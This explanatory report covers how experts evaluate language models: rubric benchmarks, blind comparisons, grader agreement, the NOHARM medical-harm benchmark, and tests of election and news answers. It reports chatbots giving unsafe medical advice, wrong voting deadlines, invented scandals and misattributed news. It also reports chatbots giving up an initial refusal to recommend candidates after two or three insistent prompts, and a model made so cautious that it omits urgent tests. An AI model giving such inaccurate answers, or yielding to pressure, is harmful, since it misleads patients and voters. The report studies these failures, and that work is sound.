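Rubrics take a lot of expert time. ProfBench's experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the question and criteria and grading three answers, so the whole set took roughly 800 to 1,600 hours. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rubric for summaries of legal cases took more than ten hours, although it could be used for 100 cases. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, a language model drafted the rubrics and experts revised them. This probably saves time, but experts may be less likely to notice omissions in a draft than to correct its errors.

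Even careful rubrics contain disputed criteria. When Scale AI asked independent experts to check the criteria in PRBench, the experts endorsed 93.9% of them. Each question has nearly 18 criteria, so on average about one criterion per rubric is disputed.

The wording of a rubric item matters as well, because an answer can cover a point and get it wrong. "Discusses the filing deadline" is much easier to satisfy than "states that the deadline is 30 days". Ruan and colleagues found that models produced content for more than 67% of the items experts required. But when that content was compared with expert-written answers, the best model scored only 26.8% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and unsupported content. Those models are now old, but rubric writers still face the same problem.

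### Scores on PRBench and ProfBench

When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best scores were 51% in finance and 50% in law. On the half of each field's questions where the tested models had done worst, the best scores were 39% and 37%.

Scores have risen since then. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is first on the legal leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, with 61%. Scale Labs also ranks it first in finance, with about 60%. These appear to be scores on the full sets, because GPT-5 Pro's legal score is still 50%, so they shouldn't be compared with the original 37% and 39%.

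In the legal ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43%, oddly lower than the 49% of GPT-5, which is more than a year older. The newer model seems unlikely to know less law. It may write shorter answers, or answer in a way that earns fewer points under these rubrics, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

GPT-5 had the best score on ProfBench in October 2025, with 65.9% overall. It scored 80% in consulting, 64% in finance and 49% in physics. The spread between fields was wider on *Xpertbench*, where the best overall score was 66% and GPT-5.4 scored 85% in finance and 43% in science and engineering. NVIDIA's *ProfBench* leaderboard has a newer table from June 2026, but its results aren't comparable with the 2025 scores because models were given only the question, without the reference documents they had in 2025.

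### Blind comparison of two answers

Experts can often tell which of two answers is better even when they would struggle to describe a perfect one. GDPval's main results rely on such comparisons. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, supplied tasks from their own work along with the finished product. A model does the same task. Another expert in that occupation then reads the request and ranks the pieces of work without being told who or what produced each one.

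In the 2025 results, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest figure among seven models. Each model did 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At the reported average of 109 minutes and $86 per review, these would cost about $170,000. The true cost is probably lower, because the average covers only the first time an expert graded a given task. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) avoids this expense by using a language model as the judge.

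A win rate measures how often experts prefer a model's work to someone else's, not how often that work is wrong. A report can win despite a dangerous mistake if the other report contains the same one. Losing doesn't make a report wrong either, since experts considered most of GPT-5's losing work usable or even better than the professional's. The win rate also depends on the opponent, so a model with the same error rate will win more often against a junior lawyer than against a senior partner.

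### How to measure agreement between experts

All four methods depend on people who sometimes disagree. Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 answers. They both flag the same 15 as wrong, pass the same 75, and disagree on the other 10. They agree on 90% of the answers, but they would often agree by chance because both pass most answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the ten splits fall evenly, each physician flags 20 answers and passes 80. Two graders who did that at random would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the answers and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible:

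κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

The correction matters most when errors are rare. Suppose both physicians flag 1 answer, both pass 89, and they again disagree on 10, with each flagging 5. They still agree on 90%, but kappa falls to about 0.11. Of the 11 answers that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 1. A study of a very reliable model can therefore report high percent agreement even when its graders rarely agree on which answers are wrong.

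On PRBench, pairs of experts agreed on 79.6% of their judgments about whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.589. GDPval's graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. Agreement was much higher on ProfBench, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two graders) of 0.912. Its criteria may be more clear-cut, and the repeated rounds of review probably helped. High agreement doesn't prove that graders are right, because experts with the same training can share a misconception.

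### Careless mistakes and professional disputes

Graders can disagree because one of them was careless. A physician might overlook a wrong dose, for example, and would change the grade if a colleague pointed it out. But two competent physicians can also read the same advice closely and disagree about whether the patient should go to hospital tonight or see a doctor tomorrow. Kappa, a measure of agreement between graders, doesn't distinguish between these cases. To tell them apart, researchers can show each grader the other's reasons and ask them to grade the answer again. If they still disagree, the cause is probably a difference in judgment rather than an oversight.

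Researchers also need a rule for the answers on which graders split. In the example with 15 shared flags and 10 splits, the choice of rule has a large effect on the error rate:

| Rule | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Count an answer as wrong only if both graders flag it | 15% |
| Drop the ten disputed answers | 16.7% (15 of 90) |
| Average the two graders' rates | 20% |
| Count an answer as wrong if either grader flags it | 25% |
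| Let a third expert decide the ten disputed answers | 15% to 25% |

Adding graders works well to correct for carelessness. If each grader independently overlooks a fifth of the real errors, a majority vote of three overlooks about a tenth, so the measured error rate rises towards the true one. But adding graders can't resolve real disagreement among experts. If 55% of qualified physicians would reject an answer, a random panel of three will reject it about 57% of the time, so the verdict depends largely on who is on the panel.

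Counting an answer as wrong only when every grader fails it produces few false alarms, but adding graders can only lower the measured error rate, because each one might pass the answer. Having a third expert settle disagreements takes little extra work, since that person reads only the disputed answers. This is sensible for correcting slips, but when experts really disagree, one person's opinion decides the score. Dropping disputed answers takes even less work. *Xpertbench* went further and excluded tasks that rested on subjective preference before testing any model.

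It is better to correct the slips and report the disputes separately. If six of the ten splits are slips, and three of those six answers are wrong, the result is 18% wrong and 4% disputed. Readers can then decide how to treat the 4%.

### Who the graders are and what can influence them

Blinding keeps graders from favouring a product or marking down a machine, but it is hard to do completely because the answers themselves can reveal which model wrote them. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the style alone because they did not want to alter the work. Arnal and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answers to each question.

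Graders need the right specialty, because a dermatologist might pass an answer about heart failure that a cardiologist would flag. They often need local knowledge too. PRBench's 182 contributors wrote only about their own areas of expertise, but its questions involve 114 countries and territories, so few places can have had several local experts to check each other's work. About 61% of Xpertbench's contributors came from leading Chinese universities, so its standards for a good legal or medical answer may not suit other countries.

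Presentation affects scores more under some methods than others. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. OpenAI later raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work, above all the formatting. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, so good presentation alone can't raise a score much. A confident tone may also sway graders. PRBench partly counters this with criteria for how an answer deals with missing or ambiguous information.

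Longer answers tend to earn more rubric points because they cover more ground. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing GPT-5's verbosity setting:

| Verbosity | Average length (characters) | ProfBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,732 | 62.2% |
| Medium | 5,388 | 65.2% |
| High | 7,133 | 66.3% |

The effect is modest, and length can't make up for a weaker model. GPT-5-nano wrote more than twice as much as OpenAI's o3 but scored 50%, compared with o3's 61%. Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes, as with Westlaw's tool, so a developer that trains its model to write more could raise both the model's rubric score and its error rate.

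## How often does medical advice from language models risk serious harm?

Published estimates of how often language models give harmful medical advice range from about 3% to about 33% of answers, depending on the model, the questions and the definition of harm. The most thorough estimate comes from NOHARM, a benchmark for which physicians rated a long list of possible actions in each of 100 cases. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues described it in *First, do NOHARM* in December 2025 and revised it substantially in July 2026. In the revised version, acting on a system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

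### One hundred consultations between doctors

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. A primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient writes to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 of these exchanges and kept 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply. They selected ten of the most often consulted specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology. Three physicians then read the exchanges and picked 149 with enough detail and clinical significance.

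Specialists reviewed the candidate cases, and a single objection was enough to exclude one. The final set has ten cases from each specialty. The physicians had changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect patients. Reviewers also made small changes to 61% of the cases to supply missing information or remove advice that reflected one hospital's habits.

The revised benchmark adds 1,000 variants that change details physicians chose because they should not affect the right advice. The resulting 1,100 tasks still describe only 100 patients, so the variants, like repeated runs of the same question, provide little information about how a system would do with other patients.

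### How the physicians rated 4,249 possible actions

A specialist's reply is mostly a list of things to do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or referring the patient. Wu and colleagues therefore tried to list in advance what a doctor might plausibly do in each case. They asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations, which produced 17,278 options. Many were near-duplicates, such as "order HIV blood test" and "order HIV screen". A physician merged these with the help of two models, leaving 4,249 options, or about 42 per case.

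Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing each other's scores. Their 9-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA method, a standard way to judge whether a treatment is appropriate, with the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm. Under the RAND/UCLA method, raters judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Low scores mean the action is inappropriate, middle scores that its value is uncertain, and high scores that it is appropriate. The severity of the possible harm determines how far the score should be from the middle. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could.

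The researchers illustrate this with a simple urinary tract infection. A good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic, and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission, and leaving out the antibiotic would be an error of omission. The scoring rules allow for alternatives, so a system isn't penalized for choosing either of two equally good antibiotics.

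An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If one rated it moderate, it counts as moderate. Requiring unanimity lowers the measured rate of severe errors. If each physician independently had an 80% chance of recognizing a severe error as severe, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

The three physicians' scores for options they considered appropriate or inappropriate fell within a 3-point range in 95.5% of cases. But that range can include both a 7 and a 9, which is the difference between a mild and a severe omission. On a stricter measure, which allows at most one physician to differ slightly from the other two, they agreed in 84% of cases.

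An automated grader then reads each system's answer and decides which of the listed options the answer recommends. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively), which is good evidence that it can do this job. The job is easier than judging medical advice from scratch, because the physicians have already decided which options are dangerous.

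### Results for general models and clinical tools

The main result is the share of cases with at least one severe error:

case harm rate = cases with one or more severe errors / all cases

A single mistake can put a patient at risk of serious harm, so a system can get most steps right and still have a high rate of risky cases. Suppose a case has five steps that would be dangerous to leave out, and a system includes each one 97% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will miss at least one step in about 14% of such cases (1 − 0.97⁵).

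Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models but focused on 20 of them, along with four clinical tools, which are products for doctors that use retrieval-augmented generation. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that the rates among general-purpose models ran from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to about 24.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

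The clinical tools' lead over the general models is less certain than it appears. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, although the tools stayed ahead as a group. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues. According to its title, general-purpose models outperform specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks. A hospital would be unwise to assume that a product is safer just because its maker sells it to doctors.

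How doctors access a product may also affect how well it performs. Every clinical product with both results available scored lower on the original cases when the researchers tested it by hand than when they used the automated connection meant for developers. The two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times, so software updates may explain part of the difference.

Every model also did worse on the variants than on the original cases, although the right advice was the same. The drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models. A doctor who describes the same patient slightly differently may therefore get more dangerous advice, and testing only one version of each case would have missed this.

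Memorized answers probably don't distort the scores much. The researchers published some cases and kept the rest private, and systems that did well on one set also did well on the other (a correlation of 0.95). To see how memorization would affect the scores, they gave two models the answers to the public cases. Both models became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern.

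### Errors of omission and errors of commission

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system left out an important test or warning rather than recommending something dangerous. Omissions are easy to overlook in ordinary use because a reader can check the advice on the page but has to know some medicine to notice what is missing.

The researchers also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. Relying on it could have caused severe harm in 37% of the 100 cases, a higher rate than for any real system. Such a system makes only errors of omission, so about 37 cases must contain a step that all three physicians considered dangerous to skip, and no omission in the other 63 can count as severe.

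The systems' results look worse when omissions are counted only over the 37 cases where a critical step could be left out. If four-fifths of the worst system's 24.6% came from omissions, it left out a critical step in about 20 of those cases, or roughly half. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives about 7, or a fifth. The worst system would have recommended something severely harmful in about 5 of all 100 cases, and GPT-5.5 in about 2. These are rough estimates, because the four-fifths figure covers all the systems together and one case can contain several errors.

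Making a model more cautious does not necessarily make it safer. In the first version of the study, the researchers compared a prompt that asked for at most five recommendations unless more were necessary with one that asked for the greatest benefit and least harm. Removing the limit made GPT-5's advice safer but Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice less safe. With the limit, GPT-5 tended to recommend few things of doubtful value, while Gemini already recommended more of them. A developer that trains a model only to avoid saying anything dangerous could therefore end up with one that fails to send patients for urgent tests.

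### Does one answer in ten put a patient at risk?

Klaus and MacCarthy write that GPT-5.5's health responses have the potential for severe harm "almost one in ten times". That fairly describes the results for the cases NOHARM tested, but it is misleading about health answers in general.

The main problem is how the physicians chose the cases. Doctors usually ask a specialist only about puzzling cases, and the physicians then picked 149 of 4,356 exchanges (about 3%), partly for their clinical significance. A question about a mild cold offers few chances to make a severe error, so leaving such questions out raises the error rate. The physicians also wanted plenty of detail, which chatbot users often leave out, and this made the cases easier. For routine questions, the first effect is probably larger, but the benchmark can't measure by how much.

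The number of cases is also small. Treating the benchmark as 100 independent cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 16% for GPT-5.5's rate of 8.9%.

The grader may also count too many omissions, because it treats advice that an answer only implies as missing. For example, an answer might send a patient with chest pain to the emergency department without mentioning an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), which the department would do anyway. The scoring rules waive the penalty where one listed option includes another, but they can't cover every such case. Since omissions dominate the results, even a modest number of such mistakes would matter.

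The rate could also be too low, even for these 100 cases. The list of options came from language models, so if all eight left out an important step and no physician added it, a system that missed that step would not be penalized. The unanimity rule could also lower the rate.

Finally, the rate measures potential harm, since no patient received the advice. It is calculated as if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. A doctor would often fill in a missing step, but a patient at home is less likely to, so omissions may be more dangerous in a consumer chatbot than in the consultations NOHARM uses.

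Wu and colleagues accept several of these points. They state that the scores are not real-world event rates, and that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients or to simple primary care visits. They describe most of the cases as puzzling but not urgent. They acknowledge that the ratings reflect how doctors practise at academic medical centres. They also acknowledge that the scoring treats most actions as independent, although real decisions are often linked.

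The defence of the benchmark is that it uses the kind of questions doctors already ask AI and keeps much of the uncertainty and distracting detail that exam questions remove. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary answers would tend to miss rare, severe failures, and physicians couldn't repeat the review for every new model. This is a good argument for testing difficult cases, as long as readers don't treat the result as the error rate in everyday use.

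They also argue that any risk from AI should be compared with the risks of the alternatives. Many patients wait a long time to see a specialist, and doctors make mistakes too. In the study's trial, physicians with AI assistance scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. The comparison with doing nothing is less persuasive, because a doctor without AI would usually still take some action.

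### Why the two versions give different figures

The first version of NOHARM reported potentially severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases across 31 models, and the revised version reports up to 24.6%. The difference between these figures doesn't show that models became more dangerous over time.

Both figures are maximums, so they depend on which system did worst. The revised study tested a different set of systems, with 20 general models and four clinical tools in its main results, and it included some older models to show progress over time. Adding one weak model can raise the maximum even if every other model improves.

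The test changed as well. In the first version, the researchers averaged each model's results over ten runs with the restrained prompt and ten with the permissive one. In the revised version, they compared answers to prompts that had no special instructions against answers to prompts that encouraged completeness. They also added the 1,000 variants, on which every model did worse. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can attribute the extra 2.4 points to any one cause.

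### Questions that patients type into search engines

NOHARM's questions come from doctors. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on the much shorter questions that patients ask, such as "How do you treat white patches?" The researchers took 91 questions from HealthSearchQA, Google's collection of health searches, and used a search engine to generate another 131 about children's and women's health. All 222 are requests for advice on diagnosis or treatment. The researchers left out requests for general knowledge because acting on advice carries more risk, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for health questions as a whole.

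Between September and December 2024, the team entered each question into the public websites of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI (which runs on Llama), with no further instructions. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, and unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

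| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | between 5% and 13% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 (a few answers from 3.0) | 43.2% | 13% |

With 222 answers per chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe answers is about 3% to 9% for Claude and about 9% to 18% for GPT-4o. A single physician judged all four chatbots' answers to each question, so the study can't show how often another physician would have disagreed. Using the same physician for all four answers does make the comparison between chatbots more reliable than the individual error rates.

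Some of the unsafe answers were plainly wrong. Llama suggested applying diluted tea tree oil to the eyelids, which can damage the eye. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could express milk from an affected breast and feed it to her baby, which could give the baby a potentially fatal infection.

Other answers were dangerous only for some of the people who might have asked the question. GPT-4o suggested water, soup or herbal tea to loosen mucus in a child's throat, which is reasonable for a ten-year-old but can kill a young infant. The question didn't give the child's age, and GPT-4o answered without requesting it. Answering without requesting such details was the most common problem overall. In NOHARM, the consultation usually includes the age, so a follow-up question is less necessary.

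Physicians could also be very demanding. When a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, one physician faulted GPT-4o for not checking that it really was a penny, because a button battery needs urgent removal. The check is sensible, but many people would not call an answer bad advice for omitting it. Draelos and colleagues list the worst possible outcome for each of their examples and note that it isn't necessarily the most likely one.

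The chatbots often failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to only nine, including how to treat hypothermia and what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. For the remaining 133 questions, the quality of the advice depended on which chatbot a patient used. Asking two chatbots could therefore reveal some mistakes, although a patient would still have to decide which answer to trust.

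Draelos and colleagues' definition of "unsafe" best fits errors of commission, because it concerns harm from acting on what the chatbot wrote. The physicians had a separate category for missing information. NOHARM counts dangerous omissions as severe errors, so its rates would probably be closer to those of Draelos and colleagues if it counted only dangerous recommendations.

### The studies behind the news stories of June 2026

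In June 2026, newspapers and broadcasters carried alarming figures from two quite different studies of consumer chatbots. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, wrote in *The Irish Times* that a fifth of answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The figure comes from an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April.

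In February 2025, Tiller's team asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, for a total of 250 answers. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, subjects on which misinformation is common. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), the team designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. Two experts on each subject rated the answers.

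The team judged 19.6% of the answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic (HealthDay, *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics*, 2026). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and refused to answer only twice. These results help show whether a chatbot resists misleading questions, which are common, but the rates probably overstate what people would see with more neutral wording (The New Daily, 2026). The team also tested free versions that were well over a year old when the Irish story appeared.

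The other study, from Penn State University, is *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). KTVU covered it in *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts*, reporting that chatbots answered health questions accurately about three-quarters of the time. The paper had been public for a year before the researchers presented it at a conference in June 2026.

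Mingole and colleagues held a week-long competition in which 34 people put 212 real and imagined health concerns to four public chatbots. One of the researchers explained in ENN's *Calling Doctor GPT* that they wanted to cover what an average internet user might ask. These questions are closer to everyday use than the *BMJ Open* prompts, although a university competition may attract younger people and more unusual questions.

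Nine board-certified physicians judged about 76% of the answers accurate and about 33% potentially harmful. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% of the answers (about 19) must have been both accurate and potentially harmful. For example, an answer can be true but omit a warning to see a doctor. News coverage that gave only the accuracy figure left readers to assume that about a quarter of the answers were bad, although the physicians judged about a third potentially harmful.

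### How much the questions and definitions matter

| Study | Questions | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Difficult consultations between doctors | At least one error that three physicians rate as potentially severe | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Patients' searches for advice | Any part could harm a patient who acted on it | 5% to 13% |
| Draelos and colleagues | The same | Below a board-certified physician's standard | 21.6% to 43.2% |
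| Mingole and colleagues | Real and imagined concerns from a competition | Potentially harmful | about 33% |
| Tiller and colleagues | Prompts designed to mislead | Highly problematic | 19.6% |
| Tiller and colleagues | The same | Somewhat or highly problematic | 49.6% |

The measured rate depends heavily on which answers the definition counts, even when the answers are the same. Including somewhat problematic answers multiplies the *BMJ Open* rate by 2.5. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, Claude's rate of problematic answers is about four times its rate of unsafe ones.

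The choice of questions can matter just as much. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had one small model, Ministral-14B, answer three sets of medical questions and used five language models to score all the answers for harm. The judges classed as critical 13.4% of the answers to MedQA, 9.0% of those to MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and 2.9% of those to PubMedQA, which asks about research findings. No physicians checked the scores, and the model that wrote the answers was also one of the five judges, so the individual rates deserve little trust. But the rate varied by a factor of more than four across the question sets, even though the model, the judges and the threshold stayed the same.

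By comparison, the worst chatbot in the study by Draelos and colleagues gave unsafe answers 2.6 times as often as the best, and the gap between the best and worst general models in NOHARM is similar. A difference in rates between two studies may therefore reflect how the studies were designed more than which chatbot is safer. The models also differ in age, since the consumer studies cover chatbots from early 2025 or before and NOHARM includes models from 2026.

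For a patient asking for ordinary medical advice, the 5% to 13% from Draelos and colleagues is probably the most relevant estimate in the table, because the questions resemble what people search for and the definition is based on harm. But that estimate is two years out of date, and better models may well have lowered the rate. The higher figures are useful for narrower questions, such as how far to trust a chatbot on stem cell treatments.

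Some failures are too rare to affect these averages much. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergency scenarios as less serious than they were. That rate covers only emergencies, so a chatbot could fail this often and still have a low overall error rate.

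## How have answers about elections, news and money been tested?

A correct answer about voting, current events or tax can become wrong overnight, and it may not apply in another state. Testing such answers requires an answer key for a particular date and place. Election officials, journalists and charities already track these facts for their work, and they have run many of the tests.

### Election officials as graders in 2024

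*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes one of the first public tests. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and experts on elections and AI. Working in teams, they tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on 26 questions that a voter might ask, which produced 130 answers. The teams voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased, and a label counted if more than half of the team agreed.

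By that rule, 51% of the answers were inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. If one expert's rating had been enough to count an answer as inaccurate, the inaccurate share would have been 63%.

The officials caught mistakes that most graders would have missed. When asked how to register to vote in Nevada, four of the five models gave a deadline weeks before the election, although the state introduced same-day registration in 2019. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state and one of the graders, pointed out that anyone who got this answer close to election day and believed it would not have voted. None of the models correctly stated that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as MAGA hats, at polling places.

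GPT-4 did best, with about 20% of its answers inaccurate, compared with more than 60% for each of Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. But 20% of 26 questions is about five answers, so the confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from roughly 9% to 38%. The choice of questions also helped GPT-4. Seven of the 26 asked where to vote in a particular ZIP code. GPT-4 linked to official websites instead of listing polling places, and the graders accepted this, whereas Gemini often listed the wrong addresses and failed six of the seven. GPT-4 had a smaller lead on the other 19 questions, with about 5 wrong answers to Gemini's 10 or more.

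### The developer interface and the consumer product

The team sent its questions through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software connect directly to a model. A Meta spokesman said this made the analysis "meaningless". He wrote that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that Meta's own chatbot had answered most of the same questions by pointing users to official sources. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic had just announced a pop-up that would send Claude's users to a voting information site, but the pop-up doesn't appear in the API.

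Angwin and colleagues replied that many companies build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. They also accepted that the chatbots might do better or worse. The objection is a good reason not to quote 51% as the error rate of Meta's chatbot, but the result is still informative about apps that pass voters' questions straight to Llama 2, which would give the same sort of answer.

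### Seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms

The dispute came up again in a much larger test, which the consultancy Dewey Square Group carried out for Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the test collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions about 63 races for Congress and governor. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode.

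The result that made the news covers only October's answers about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines. NPR published it on November 2, the day before the election, in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the story, 13.9% of these answers were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistakes were serious enough that someone relying on them might turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

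The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%:

(7 × 13.9% − 33% − 25% − 10%) / 4 ≈ 7%

The overall figure of 14% is therefore a poor guide to the risk from any one product. The risk was more than twice as high for Claude users and considerably below average for users of most of the others.

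The total of 151,872 answers also makes the 14% look more precise than it is, because the total includes questions about candidates and covers more than one month. Checking every answer by hand, at one minute each, would take more than 2,500 hours, so the researchers probably graded only some of them or used software.

Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. This was the right check and it supports the result, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot verify its size or grading.

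The website may mislead fewer people, even if the text of the answers is the same, because it shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service, next to answers about elections. A voter who clicks on the banner may find the right deadline when the answer gives a wrong one.

NPR also ran its own test, which measured whether chatbots would recommend candidates rather than how accurate they were. Its reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, in which the reporters said they were in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI complained that the test was designed to provoke this response and didn't reflect ordinary use. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of Claude's US conversations in one week of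 September. Only the developer could supply that figure, which helps show how common such requests are, although 0.01% of a very large number of conversations may still be a lot of people.

### Zero errors on the public websites

States United, another American nonprofit, avoided the dispute over APIs by testing what voters see. Its researchers tested both the free version of ChatGPT, without logging in, and the AI summaries above Google's search results. They counted an answer as inaccurate if any claim they could check conflicted with a state's official election website.

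States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of testing. In autumn 2025, the researchers collected 497 answers about registration and election dates in six states and found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 answers to a wider range of questions about three states and found no errors.

This result is encouraging, but weaker evidence than 402 correct answers would suggest. In early February, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers contained only links and a few words of standard text, so they made no claims that could be wrong. The researchers also repeated questions, using at most 34 different ones across the three states. A perfect score on 34 questions is still consistent with a true error rate of nearly 9%.

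The results also depend on what counts as an error. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, but the researchers marked these answers as incomplete, not inaccurate. Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and others were still filing, accounted for much of the problem. The zero inaccuracy rate is therefore more reassuring for someone checking a registration deadline than for someone who wants to know who is running for governor.

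ChatGPT also mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers. The rate was 88.2% for questions about the nearest polling place, probably because without an address it could do little except refer the user to the state's lookup tool.

### Which places a test covers

Errors are more likely where the rules are unusual or have recently changed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, collected 2,400 answers to prompts about ten American states. It chose the states partly because their election rules had changed or were the subject of lawsuits. This is a sensible way to look for outdated answers, but the error rate for such states would probably be higher than the rate for the whole country.

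Small elections may be even harder. Demos, a British think tank, asked AI services about three constituencies before the 2026 Scottish election. The services gave misinformation in response to 34% of the questions, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections. They invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and said that voters needed identification at the polling station. Voters need it in a UK general election but not in a Scottish one, so a chatbot could easily find a page that supports the wrong answer.

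### Journalists as graders of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of news answers with the BBC and published it in October 2025. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, gives "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" as an example. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded the answers. They evaluated more than 3,000 in June and July 2025, according to the toolkit published with the results.

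They looked for several kinds of problem, including factual errors, bad sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact. The trade news story *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives the main results:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy error, such as invented or outdated details | 20% |

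The story's headline misdescribes the 45% figure, because at least 25% of the answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy error. For example, an answer might state a fact correctly but credit it to an outlet that never reported it, which can damage the outlet's reputation. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often the facts were wrong. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that 81% of answers had at least one problem when the journalists counted minor ones.

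Gemini raised the average because 76% of its answers had significant issues, mostly with sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

In an earlier, smaller study published in February 2025, the BBC found significant issues in 51% of answers to its questions. ASIS International gives the later figure as 37%, which seems to cover only the BBC's share of the new study, since the rate across all the broadcasters was 45%. A fall of 14 points within a year is a substantial improvement.

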